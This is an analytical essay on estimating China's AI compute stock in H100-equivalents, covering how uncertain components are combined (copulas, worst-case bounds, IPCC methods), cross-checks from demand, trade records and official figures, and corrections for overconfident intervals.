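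The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which needs only small changes to the procedure. The analyst draws the correlated z values as in step 5, converts each one to a percentile with the normal distribution function, and reads off the component's value at that percentile. For lognormal components, this gives the same results as before. The method also works for a forecast of legal imports with one peak near zero and another near 600,000 H100e. The 20th percentile of that forecast might be in the lower peak and the 60th in the upper one, and the copula determines how much smuggling is likely in each case.

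If smuggled chips and remote access are independent, the chance that both are above their 95th percentiles is 0.25%. If they always move together, it is 5%. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.2%, and a Student-t copula with the same correlation makes it higher. The Student-t copula may suit this problem better, because if smuggling is three times the median, analysts have probably badly misjudged how much Chinese firms can hide. But nobody has data on such extremes, so comparing results from both copulas is more informative than arguing for one.

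The correlation between the z values also differs slightly from the correlation between the amounts of compute in H100e. With ChinaTalk's ranges, a correlation of 0.5 between the z values for smuggled chips and remote access becomes about 0.45 between the amounts, because both distributions are skewed. Anyone who reports a correlation should say whether it is between the z values or the amounts.

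### When the dependence is unknown

An analyst who trusts the individual ranges but doesn't know how their errors are linked can still put bounds on the distribution of the total. G. D. Makarov published such bounds for the sum of two variables in 1981, answering a question from Andrey Kolmogorov. *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum* (Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer, 1987) used copulas to show that Makarov's bounds follow from an older inequality and that no tighter bounds are possible without more information. *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (Downs and Williamson, 1990) developed numerical methods for calculating such bounds.

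A very high total can be more likely than it would be if all the errors moved together. Suppose two components each have values in their top 5% that are spread evenly between 100 and 140. If they always move together, there is a 5% chance that the total is above 200, the sum of their 95th percentiles. Now suppose that both are still in their top 5% at the same time, but within that 5% the higher values of one come with the lower values of the other. Then 140 goes with 100, 130 with 110 and 120 with 120, so there is a 5% chance that the total is 240.

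For two components A and B, the highest possible 95th percentile of the total is the smallest value of

(A's percentile at 95% + u) + (B's percentile at 100% − u)

for any u between 0 and 5%. For smuggled chips and remote access, the smallest value is at u = 1.9%. It adds the 96.9th percentile of smuggled chips (1.56 million) to the 98.1th percentile of remote access (2.08 million), for a total of 3.64 million H100e. The two published upper ends add up to only 3.15 million.

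Exact bounds get much harder to calculate with more components. Kreinovich and Ferson show in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But there is a simple upper limit on the 95th percentile of the total for ChinaTalk's four components. Each component has a 1.25% chance of being above its 98.75th percentile, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%, however they are linked. The four 98.75th percentiles add up to 6.0 million H100e, so the 95th percentile of the total can't be higher than that. Assigning more of the 5% to smuggled chips and remote access lowers the limit to about 5.65 million.

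The true worst case is not far below this. If smuggled chips and remote access are in their top 5% in the same rounds but offset each other within that range, as above, they total at least 3.64 million. If legal imports and domestic production are also in their top 5% in those rounds, they add at least 570,000 and 1.1 million respectively, which gives a 5% chance of a total above 5.3 million. By the same reasoning, the lower end of the interval can't be below about 1.5 million.

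*Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for banks, which must add up losses from different businesses. Value-at-Risk is the financial term for an upper percentile of losses. The paper gives an even cruder limit, which multiplies the largest of the four 98.75th percentiles by four. Here that limit is 8.8 million, so it is useful only for catching programming errors. The paper also improves on the Rearrangement Algorithm, which gives a closer answer. The algorithm starts with a table in which each column holds values from one component's top 5%. It keeps reordering the values within each column so that each component's largest values are in the rows where the other components add up to the least. When reordering stops helping, the smallest row total is close to the worst-case percentile.

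These bounds depend on the shape of each distribution beyond its 95th percentile, which can't be determined from ChinaTalk's intervals. A heavier tail than the lognormal's would raise them. The worst case also requires an odd pattern in which two components are extreme together, but within that extreme range, one is lower when the other is higher. A weak version is conceivable. Strong Chinese demand could push both smuggling and renting to very high levels, and a limited supply of Blackwells in Southeast Asia could then make more of one mean less of the other. It would be strange for the pattern to be close to perfect, though.

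The range of 1.5 to 5.65 million is useful as a stress test but too wide to publish as the estimate. Complete ignorance about dependence is rare, and *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) calls for methods that use whatever partial information exists. Here, that information is the list of causes, which points to correlations between 0 and 0.5 for most pairs. Those correlations put the lower end between 2.0 and 2.2 million and the upper end between 4.1 and 4.5 million.

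### How greenhouse-gas inventories do the same sum

Governments face a similar problem when they report national greenhouse-gas emissions. They estimate emissions from power plants, cars, cattle and soils separately, usually by multiplying an amount of activity by an emission factor, and then add the results. Rules published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, describe two approaches to this problem (IPCC, 2006).

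Approach 1 squares the uncertainties, adds them and takes the square root, which is the variance formula without its covariance terms. It works best when each standard deviation is less than 30% of the mean. Legal imports (11%) and domestic production (19%) meet that condition, but remote access (35%) and smuggled chips (71%) don't. Applying Approach 1 to ChinaTalk's components gives a symmetrical 90% interval of 2.0 to 4.0 million around the mean of 3.0 million. The simulation with independent errors gives 2.2 to 4.1 million, so Approach 1's interval is too low at both ends because it ignores the long right tails. Approach 1 had a similar problem with the British inventory for 2003, where it gave plus or minus 17%, while a simulation gave 6% below the mean to 17% above it.

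Approach 2 is Monte Carlo simulation, which the IPCC recommends when uncertainties are large, skewed or correlated. The uncertainties in China's compute are all three. The IPCC suggests running the simulation until the ends of the interval are stable to within about 1%. For ChinaTalk's total, 10,000 rounds leave a typical sampling error of about 20,000 H100e in the upper end, and 200,000 rounds leave about 5,000. Both errors are far smaller than the effect of the correlations. The IPCC uses 95% intervals, so its formulas need 1.645 in place of 1.96 to give a 90% interval.

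Several of the IPCC's rules on dependence carry over directly. It advises analysts to define the components so that they are as independent as possible, and to merge those that are linked by subtraction. Merging would work well for Megaspeed, because the 136,000 imported GPUs are much better documented than the split between smuggled and rented chips. Under another rule, a correlation matters only if it is strong and connects two inputs that both have a large effect on the total. The IPCC also suggests calculating two limiting cases, one with independent errors and one in which the errors always move together. For ChinaTalk, the first gives 2.2 to 4.1 million and the second gives 1.75 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk published only the second range, and readers would have learned more from seeing both.

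The IPCC's example of a simulation with linked errors is Ogle and colleagues' inventory of carbon in American farm soils. They assumed that a farming practice affects soil carbon the same way every year, so they used the same random draw for the first and last years. The soil carbon values for different regions came from separate datasets, so they drew those independently. An estimate of China's compute could likewise draw the share of Blackwells once per round and use it for both smuggled chips and remote access. This is often easier to justify than a correlation, because the shared input has a concrete meaning.

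*Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) updates these rules and explains that Approach 1 can handle only complete correlation or none, so partial correlation requires a simulation. It also works through an example in which farms store cattle manure in three ways, and the three shares must add up to 100%. Ignoring that constraint gives an uncertainty of 37.2% for methane emissions, while including it gives 36.4%. The difference is small because one storage method produces most of the methane. Similarly, uncertainty about where Nvidia's chips went would barely affect the access total if nearly all the candidates were in Chinese hands somewhere.

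Positive correlation has the opposite effect on a change over time, because an error that occurs in both years largely cancels out. On the earlier figures, China's stock of domestic chips grows by 97% during 2026, from 904,000 to 1.78 million H100e. If the conversion factors for these chips are all 10% too high, both stocks are overstated by the same proportion and the increase is still 97%. An analyst who drew new conversion factors for each year would make the growth rate look far more uncertain than it is. The analyst should therefore use the same factors for both years in each round and calculate the growth within that round.

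## Does agreement between different methods confirm a total?

A day after ChinaTalk published Aqib Zakaria's sum of the four components, it ran a second estimate by Nick Corvino. Corvino estimated how much AI work Chinese companies do and how many chips they would need for it, rather than counting chips. Both analysts arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and they compared numbers only after finishing. Zakaria wrote that the match suggests they "may be on the right track". Whether it does depends on how likely Corvino was to get 2.8 million even if the true total were, say, 1.5 or 5 million.

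### From workloads to chips

In ChinaTalk's demand-side article, Corvino first estimates that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendations, video generation, surveillance and other uses needs about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item, at 50,000, is businesses that build AI models into their own software. Corvino scaled this figure from American data. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers need about 41,000 H100e. Corvino added a rough allowance for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

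Training needs a different calculation because it comes in bursts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model, which Corvino raised by half, suspecting that Chinese developers underreport. The likely runs of some twenty developers, plus video, image and driving models, add up to 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 70 times the adjusted V3 figure. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides about 2,336 hours a year, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

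| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Inference running at any moment | 237,000 |
| Divide by 55%, the share of deployed inference chips at work | 431,000 |
| Add the training clusters | 558,000 |
| Divide by 20%, the share of the whole fleet in operation | 2.8 million |

The last step divides the result of the earlier steps by 20%, which multiplies it by five. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and commonly proposed ranges, and considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible. The total is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino also gives a range of 40 to 70% for the inference chips. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives 1.6 to 7.2 million, before allowing for error in the workloads.

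Errors in the inference workloads grow about ninefold in the total, because the method divides by 55% and then by 20%. For example, Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the conversion rate for business customers, they would need nearly 16,000. Casual queries may go to much smaller models, which would explain the difference. But using the higher figure would add about 130,000 H100e to the total, even though casual use is one of the smallest items on the list.

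### What does the 20% refer to?

ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of the chips China has bought that are running any work at a given moment. By that definition, Corvino should have divided only the compute in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training, or 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published answer. Corvino instead divided 558,000, which already includes chips that sit idle between requests and between training runs, so the calculation counts idle time twice.

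The 20% could also mean the share of chips in service, with the other 80% in transit, in reserve or not yet switched on. The arithmetic would then work, but so low a share is hard to believe. Epoch AI reports that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Chinese purchases grew at that rate, a six-month delay between sale and service would leave 37% of the chips waiting. Leaving 80% waiting would take a delay of about 21 months. If 63% were in service, the 558,000 deployed H100e would imply a fleet of about 890,000, half of Zakaria's in-country total.

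The method therefore gives 2.8 million only if one particular guess is read in a particular way. This doesn't show that China has less compute than Zakaria thinks, since Corvino may have missed a lot of work and acknowledges that possibility for surveillance and military uses.

Corvino's growth scenarios also suggest that the ratio of chips to work isn't fixed. If inference grew fivefold in 2026, roughly as fast as global token use, the method would put China's stock at 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Tenfold growth would put it at 22 million, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. Corvino doubts the upper scenarios will happen. Chinese companies could meet some of the growth by keeping their existing chips busier or making their models more efficient, in which case the 20% would no longer be accurate.

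### Are both estimates about the same chips?

Zakaria's 2.8 million includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad. Corvino describes the demand-side result as China's chip stock and applies the 20% to chips that China has purchased. If we take that literally, we should compare the demand-side result with the in-country total of 1.8 million plus any chips that Chinese companies own abroad. In that case, the two methods disagree by up to 1 million H100e.

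But Corvino also hopes to use demand to infer how much compute Chinese companies rent, which makes sense only if the workloads include those running on rented chips. In that case the comparison with 2.8 million is fair, but 20% is an oddly low utilisation rate for chips that customers pay for by the hour or reserve for years. Zakaria's 1.03 million H100e of foreign capacity could do all the work in Corvino's estimate at just 26% utilisation, leaving none for the chips in China. Either the workload estimate is too low, the foreign capacity estimate is too high, or Chinese companies leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

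The two articles don't use quite the same unit. Corvino converts tokens into the number of H100s needed to produce them, while Zakaria adds up the chips' peak arithmetic performance. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 in Zakaria's total but may produce as many tokens as an H100.

Corvino acknowledges that the demand-side method is the less precise of the two, expects the article to contain mistakes, and notes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The workloads probably don't rule out a total of 2.8 million, but they probably wouldn't have ruled out 1.5 or 5 million either.

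### Trade records from two countries

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on utilisation. Most international shipments are recorded twice, as one country's export and another's import. Economists call these paired figures mirror statistics, and a large gap between them suggests misreporting. In September 2026, Juniewicz compared the records for servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

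Smugglers have more reason to lie on the Malaysian side, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026, customs officers found 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport. The shippers had declared them as electric components and had no export permit. If the servers had gone on to China, Malaysia's export figures for servers would have left them out, but China's import figures would have included them if the Chinese importer had declared them honestly.

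There are also innocent reasons for such gaps:

- Importers usually report a price that includes freight and insurance, while exporters usually leave them out. This typically adds a few percent.
- A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, which matters little over two years.
- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to Shanghai through Hong Kong, Malaysia may list an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia.

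The last cause could be large. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) explains that Hong Kong and mainland China are separate for customs purposes, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong has long distorted the American and Chinese figures. Malaysia also makes servers in volume. Super Micro's new plant in Johor can ship up to 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce, 2025). At a placeholder price of $100,000 for a rack of ordinary servers, 32,000 racks would account for the whole $3.2 billion gap. The plant could ship that many in about six months at maximum output. China has a large server industry of its own, so it seems unlikely that so many went there, but a smaller number could explain part of the gap.

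An analyst could test this by adding Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and seeing how much of the gap remains. They could also check whether the gap existed before October 2023, when smuggling became much more profitable. China's figure for Malaysian servers is more than six times Malaysia's own. By comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations puts the cumulative gap between American and Chinese trade records for 2018 to 2024 at 1.3%, although it warns that this average hides a break in the series.

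If the whole $3.2 billion gap is smuggling, it represents about 103,000 chips at the Supermicro case's price of $31,000 each, or about 52,000 at twice that price, which some grey-market buyers pay. That is 11 to 22% of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips for the two years. The gap is therefore some evidence against very low estimates of smuggling, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the total, because smugglers can use other countries or misdeclare the goods at both ends.

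Other evidence on smuggling gives very different amounts. C4ADS traced $13.4 million of chips through third countries, about 1/240 of the Malaysian gap. It counted only chips that the records named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that some entries in those records had no weight or freight cost and suspiciously round import values. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* relays an allegation by The Information that a network in Singapore and Malaysia diverted about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion. If that is true and the chips moved in 2024 and 2025, more than half of their value must fall outside the Malaysian gap. These figures can all be right because they cover different parts of the trade.

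The October 2026 estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including domestic chips, comes from Epoch AI's import explorer, which applies customs data to the whole world. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's in-country total of 1.8 million. But this match depends on the date the 10% refers to. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, so if the 10% refers to a later, much larger world stock, it implies far more than 2 million in China. The check is also only partly independent, because customs records don't show how many chips Huawei makes, and Juniewicz worked on both the explorer and the Malaysian comparison.

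### The Chinese government's figure

A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's supply-side article points to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration from March 2026. According to the commenter, the speech put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. As quoted, the figure comes with no number format, and the format decides what it means, because a chip does more operations per second with shorter numbers:

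| If the petaflops are | H100 rating (petaflops) | China's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.979 | 803,000 |
| 16-bit | 0.989 | 1.61 million |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1.979 | 803,000 |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 24 million |

"Sparsity" refers to advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip half of the calculations, which doubles the rating. The 32-bit reading is impossible, since it would give China more compute than the whole world had. The 16-bit reading without sparsity looks most likely. You et al. note that people usually quote Huawei's chips at their 16-bit speed, and that Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C. An official adding up the compute in Chinese data centres would find 16-bit ratings easiest to use.

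But it would be a mistake to choose the 16-bit reading because 1.61 million is close to ChinaTalk's in-country total. The government figure would then agree with ChinaTalk's because the analyst picked the reading that matched it.

The quoted figure also doesn't show which chips the government counted. If it includes smuggled chips, 1.61 million is 11% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If owners of smuggled chips didn't report them, the right comparison is with legal imports and domestic production, and the government figure is 18% above their total of 1.36 million. Both differences are small, so the figure seems to support ChinaTalk's estimate whether or not the government counted the 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips. If local officials wanted their regions to look advanced, they may also have counted ordinary servers or data centres that weren't running yet. An official definition of the figure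 would help an analyst more than a more precise total.

### Nvidia's disclosure and Epoch's model

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the revenue method a rare test when he disclosed how many chips the company had sold outside China through October 2025. You and colleagues compare his figures with their own:

| | Nvidia | Epoch's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
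| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.65 million | −7% |

The last two rows, calculated from the first two at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, show how a total can look more accurate than its parts. The model overestimates Hoppers and underestimates Blackwells, so the errors nearly cancel in the chip count. Comparing only the 7 million with the 6.84 million would have made the method seem accurate to 2%.

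The Hopper match is also weaker evidence than it looks. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from its 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. You and colleagues' revenue figures came to about $126 billion, or 5 million chips at that price. They raised their assumed prices for 2024 and 2025, partly because of the disclosure. In January 2026 they found that their code had been using higher prices than they intended. Fixing the bug pushed their estimate above the number of Hoppers Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised the price assumptions again, and the total hardly changed.

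The adjustment was sensible, because Nvidia knows its sales better than anyone outside, but it meant that the model's Hopper total would have been near 4 million whether or not the original method worked. The Blackwell comparison is a better test, and the model's total was 15% too low. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million Blackwells contain about 5 million dies and Huang said 6 million. You et al. suggest that they may have assigned too little revenue to Blackwell or assumed prices that were too high, but they left the gap unresolved. Epoch has since updated its sales data, most recently on 24 November 2026, so the gap may have changed.

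An analyst can keep a disclosure useful as a test by writing down the model's prediction before using the disclosure to adjust anything. The analyst can also fit the model to part of the data, such as the Hopper sales, and test it on the rest.

Huang's figures leave out China, so we can use them to check the method but not the estimates for China. If the estimate of H20 sales were also 15% off, legal imports would change by about 34,000 H100e, or just over 1% of the access total.

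### How much should a check change the estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. For each possible total,

chance after the check = chance before × chance of this result if that total is true ÷ overall chance of this result.

A new method's result supports one total over another to the extent that the result is more likely under the first. Suppose an analyst thinks the access total is 2, 3 or 4.5 million H100e, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and a new method then gives an answer between 2.8 and 3.2 million. The table compares a rough method, which is within a factor of 2.5 of the truth 90% of the time, with a good one, which is within a factor of 1.28. The rough method is about as reliable as Corvino's, given the ranges for utilisation.

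| True total | Chance before | Chance of this result, rough method | Chance after | Chance of this result, good method | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 25% | 7.4% | 22% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 million | 50% | 9.7% | 57% | 34% | 97% |
| 4.5 million | 25% | 7.4% | 22% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

A match from the rough method raises the chance that the total is 3 million from 50% to only 57%, because that method would have given a similar answer almost as often if the true total were 2 million or 4.5 million. The same match from the good method makes 3 million almost certain.

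The analyst should also allow for the chance that the check is worthless, for instance because of a misread number format. If the good method has a 20% chance of being worthless, and would then give this result 10% of the time whatever the true total is, the probability that the total is 3 million rises to 91% instead of 97%. A model tuned until it gives 3 million would give that answer whatever the true total is, so its result wouldn't change the probability.

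For lognormal estimates with independent errors, there is a shortcut:

1 ÷ new variance = 1 ÷ old variance + 1 ÷ variance of the check,

with all variances on a log scale. With a correlation of 0.3 between its components, ChinaTalk's supply-side total has a 90% interval of 2.1 to 4.3 million H100e. A rough check that gives 2.8 million narrows this to about 2.1 to 4.2 million. A good check with the same answer narrows it to about 2.3 to 3.5 million.

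A check can be very reliable and still be of little use for estimating the total. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte's serial-number trace led to a sample unit. The trace leaves little doubt about where the 72 Blackwells in Shanghai came from, but they amount to only about 180 H100e.

The Information's allegation is much larger and much less certain, since Reuters could not verify it. ChinaTalk's figures imply about an 11% chance that fewer than 240,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That chance would fall to zero if the allegation were certainly true, all the chips had arrived by then, and each were worth one H100e. An analyst who gives the allegation a 50% chance of being true would lower the chance to about 5%, which raises the median from 452,000 to roughly 475,000 H100e. The change is small because the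 estimate already allows for unreported smuggling.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst can apply Bayes' rule by weighting each stored round by the chance of the check's result if that round's total were true, then taking percentiles from the weighted rounds. The weighting also updates the estimate for each component. With ChinaTalk's ranges and independent errors, smuggled chips account for about 84% of the variance of the in-country total. If a reliable count of every chip in China came to 1.6 million H100e, about 300,000 below the simulation's mean, the estimate for smuggled chips would fall by roughly 260,000. A count that left out smuggled chips would not justify that reduction.

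## How wide is the range that the evidence supports, and how should it be stated?

The calculations so far assume that each analyst's 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Experiments suggest that the chance is lower. Psychologists ask people for 90% intervals on questions with known answers, such as the length of the Nile, and count how many intervals contain the right number. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, put the share below 50%. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that the main cause is that people systematically make their intervals too narrow for what they know, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

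These two findings fit together. If errors follow a bell curve, a true 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle, and an interval that contains the truth half the time reaches only 0.674. The second is 41% as wide as the first. In general,

required widening = 1.645 ÷ z,

where z is the reach, in standard deviations, of an interval that contains the truth as often as the stated one really does. An analyst whose 90% intervals succeed 80% of the time should make them 1.28 times as wide. At 70% the factor is 1.59, and at 50% it is 2.44.

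Expertise doesn't seem to fix the problem. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for interval estimates about both the IT industry and the university. Experts' intervals had better midpoints but were also narrower, so they contained the right answer no more often than novices' intervals did. The same could easily happen to analysts of Chinese compute, since someone who has read every indictment will probably have both a better median and more confidence in it.

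Professional economic forecasters have a mixed record of judging their own uncertainty. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, and when they were completely certain they were right only two-thirds of the time. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reported that forecasters judged their own errors fairly well up to a year ahead but not beyond that. Analysts who estimate chip smuggling lack the feedback these forecasters get every quarter, because they have never been told how many chips were really smuggled.

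### How much of this carries over?

Part of this overconfidence may come from how researchers ask the question. In an experiment described in a post co-written by Mandelkern, people who gave an 80% interval directly captured the right answer 39% of the time, compared with 57% when they judged the low and high ends separately. *The three faces of overconfidence*, by Collins, quotes a passage that cites Moore, Tenney and Haran for hit rates below 50% but concedes that ordinary people are unfamiliar with confidence intervals. Compute analysts do know what a 90% interval is, and they spend weeks on one number.

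Applying the largest correction to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would also give strange results. Widening its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e by a factor of 2.44 on a log scale gives about 90,000 to 5.7 million. The upper end would be more than a quarter of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

A simulation can still produce too narrow a range, because people choose its inputs. Epoch's range for the detection rate is a judgment, as is ChinaTalk's multiplier for undiscovered cloud compute. If the ranges chosen for such inputs are too narrow, the range for the total will be too. To gauge this risk, it seems reasonable to assume that the published 90% intervals contain the true value about 80% of the time, though no data on this field can confirm it.

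### What revisions reveal

Revisions partly test whether an estimate's intervals were wide enough. If revised estimates repeatedly fall outside the earlier intervals, those intervals were too narrow. Two of the most informative revisions can't be tested this way because the earlier estimates were given without intervals.

ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of the Supermicro indictment. The new 90% interval is 176,000 to 565,000. ChinaTalk doesn't give the old interval, but if it had the same proportions as the new one, it ran from about 135,000 to 435,000, and the revised median was well inside it.

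That is a weak pass, because a revised median isn't the truth. It reflects one more piece of evidence, and others will follow. If an analyst's ranges are honest, then on average

(spread before)² = (spread after)² + (typical revision)²,

where the spreads are standard deviations on a log scale. ChinaTalk's new interval has a spread of about 0.35, and the revision was 0.26. If revisions of that size are typical, the earlier interval should have been about 115,000 to 495,000, to leave room for both the news and the uncertainty that remained after it.

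By the same formula, ChinaTalk's new interval allows for fewer than two more independent revisions as large as the last one, because 0.35² is only 1.8 times 0.26². ChinaTalk also warns that every new data point can "wildly alter the estimate". If that warning is right, the interval is too narrow.

You and colleagues revised their estimate of Google's TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, in January 2026. The new version had 36% more compute but only 5% more chips and 3% more spending. Experts had told them that Google's suppliers switch from one TPU generation to the next faster than the earlier model assumed. With faster transitions, roughly the same money buys more of the newer chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar. They also assumed a lower profit margin for the supplier.

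Their changelog doesn't state the earlier interval for TPU compute either, so a reader can't tell whether the 36% revision fell outside it. A revision of that size would have fallen outside both of their Huawei intervals, though the TPU interval may have been wider. The top of the Huawei interval is 33% above the median for 2024 and 17% above it for 2025.

The 2023 smuggling forecast appears to have failed, because its 95% interval lies below Epoch's current median. The other two cases are revisions that can't be scored from the published record. Three cases are too few to show how often the field's ranges are right, but they suggest that new assumptions about how a market works can move an estimate to the edge of its stated range or beyond.

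### Input uncertainty and structural uncertainty

The TPU revision illustrates structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a model has the right form. A simulation handles input uncertainty, such as whether an H20 cost $10,000 or $15,000, by drawing different values for the input. But if the model assumes that two chip generations overlap for several quarters when the factory really switches at once, every draw will contain that error.

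Running more simulation rounds doesn't help with either problem, because it only reduces random sampling error and leaves the analyst's assumptions unchanged. With 200,000 rounds, that error is about 5,000 H100e at the upper end of ChinaTalk's total. With 20 million rounds, it would fall to about 500, but the interval would still be more than a million H100e wide.

Better evidence about the inputs reduces input uncertainty. To account for structural uncertainty, the analyst has to build a second model and give it some weight. Epoch did something like this by modelling both diversion and resale, but it then averaged the draws, which narrowed the resulting range.

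Allowing for a small chance that a different model is right can raise the upper end of an estimate much more than its median. For example, SemiAnalysis claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, which is 1.1 to 3.75 million H100e, depending on the chips and on what the power figure includes. Suppose, as a placeholder, that there is a 15% chance that this range is right for the end of 2025 and an 85% chance that Epoch's is. In a mixture of the two, the median for smuggled chips rises from 660,000 to about 740,000 H100e, and the 95th percentile rises from 1.6 to 2.5 million.

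### The in-country total with Epoch AI's smuggling figure

ChinaTalk's total uses its own smuggling estimate of 452,000 H100e. Epoch's later estimate draws on more cases and uses two methods, so it's worth recalculating the total with Epoch's figure. No source has published the results below, which come from applying the earlier recalculation's fitting method to published medians and intervals.

| Component | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
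|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 54,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 438,000 | 86% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 167,000 | 13% |
| **In-country total** | **2.0 million** | **1.5 to 3.0 million** | 472,000 | |

The interval in the last row assumes independent errors. Adding the low ends and the high ends separately gives 1.2 to 3.3 million, and assuming a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of errors gives about 1.4 to 3.1 million.

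The variance shares, which also assume independent errors, show which components make the range wide. Knowing the exact number of legally imported chips would reduce the standard deviation of the total only from 472,000 to 469,000 H100e. Domestic production is the largest component but contributes only an eighth of the variance.

The same calculation, done on a log scale, also works for the inputs to Epoch's diversion model. The detection rate, which Epoch puts at 10 to 80%, accounts for about 88% of the total uncertainty. The number of Supermicro and Megaspeed chips that reached China adds about 9%, most of it from Megaspeed, and the general allowance for false or exaggerated reports adds about 4% (the shares are rounded). Together, the three inputs imply a range whose top is about nine times its bottom, the same ratio as in the range Epoch published for that model. Sales per vendor are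 likewise the main source of uncertainty in the resale model. The width of the range for all the chips in China therefore depends mostly on guesses about the detection rate and sales per vendor, which both describe trade that nobody has observed.

### Adding cloud compute

The access total depends on which estimate of rented compute the analyst uses:

| Treatment of cloud compute | Median (H100e) | 90% interval, independent errors | Ends added |
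|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (in-country total) | 2.0 million | 1.5 to 3.0 million | 1.2 to 3.3 million |
| King's 670,000, held fixed | 2.7 million | 2.2 to 3.6 million | 1.9 to 3.9 million |
| ChinaTalk's 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.1 million | 2.4 to 4.3 million | 1.8 to 5.1 million |

The second row looks more precise than it is. Its interval is no wider than the in-country one because King gives no interval around 670,000, so the calculation treats that figure as exact. Epoch AI warns readers that a missing interval in its own data means it has no probabilistic model for the figure, not that it is sure of it. King's other bound, about 9 million, would allow an access total of up to 11 million if the in-country total were held at 2.0 million, but we leave it out of the table because it is only a ceiling on supply.

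The third row is the best of the three for a published estimate because it includes uncertainty about the rentals. Its interval is about 1.9 million H100e wide, compared with 1.5 million for the in-country total. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together gives wider ranges, about 2 million H100e without cloud compute and 3.2 million with it.

This row combines ChinaTalk's cloud estimate with Epoch's smuggling estimate, so it may count Megaspeed's chips twice. Subtracting the overlap as in the earlier example lowers the median to about 3.0 million. If every pair of components also has a correlation of 0.3, the interval is about 2.1 to 4.4 million.

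These intervals still assume that the published ranges are as reliable as their labels claim. Widening them on a log scale gives:

| How often the 90% intervals really succeed | In-country total (H100e) | Access total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 to 3.1 million | 2.1 to 4.4 million |
| 80% | 1.3 to 3.5 million | 1.9 to 4.9 million |
| 70% | 1.2 to 3.9 million | 1.7 to 5.6 million |

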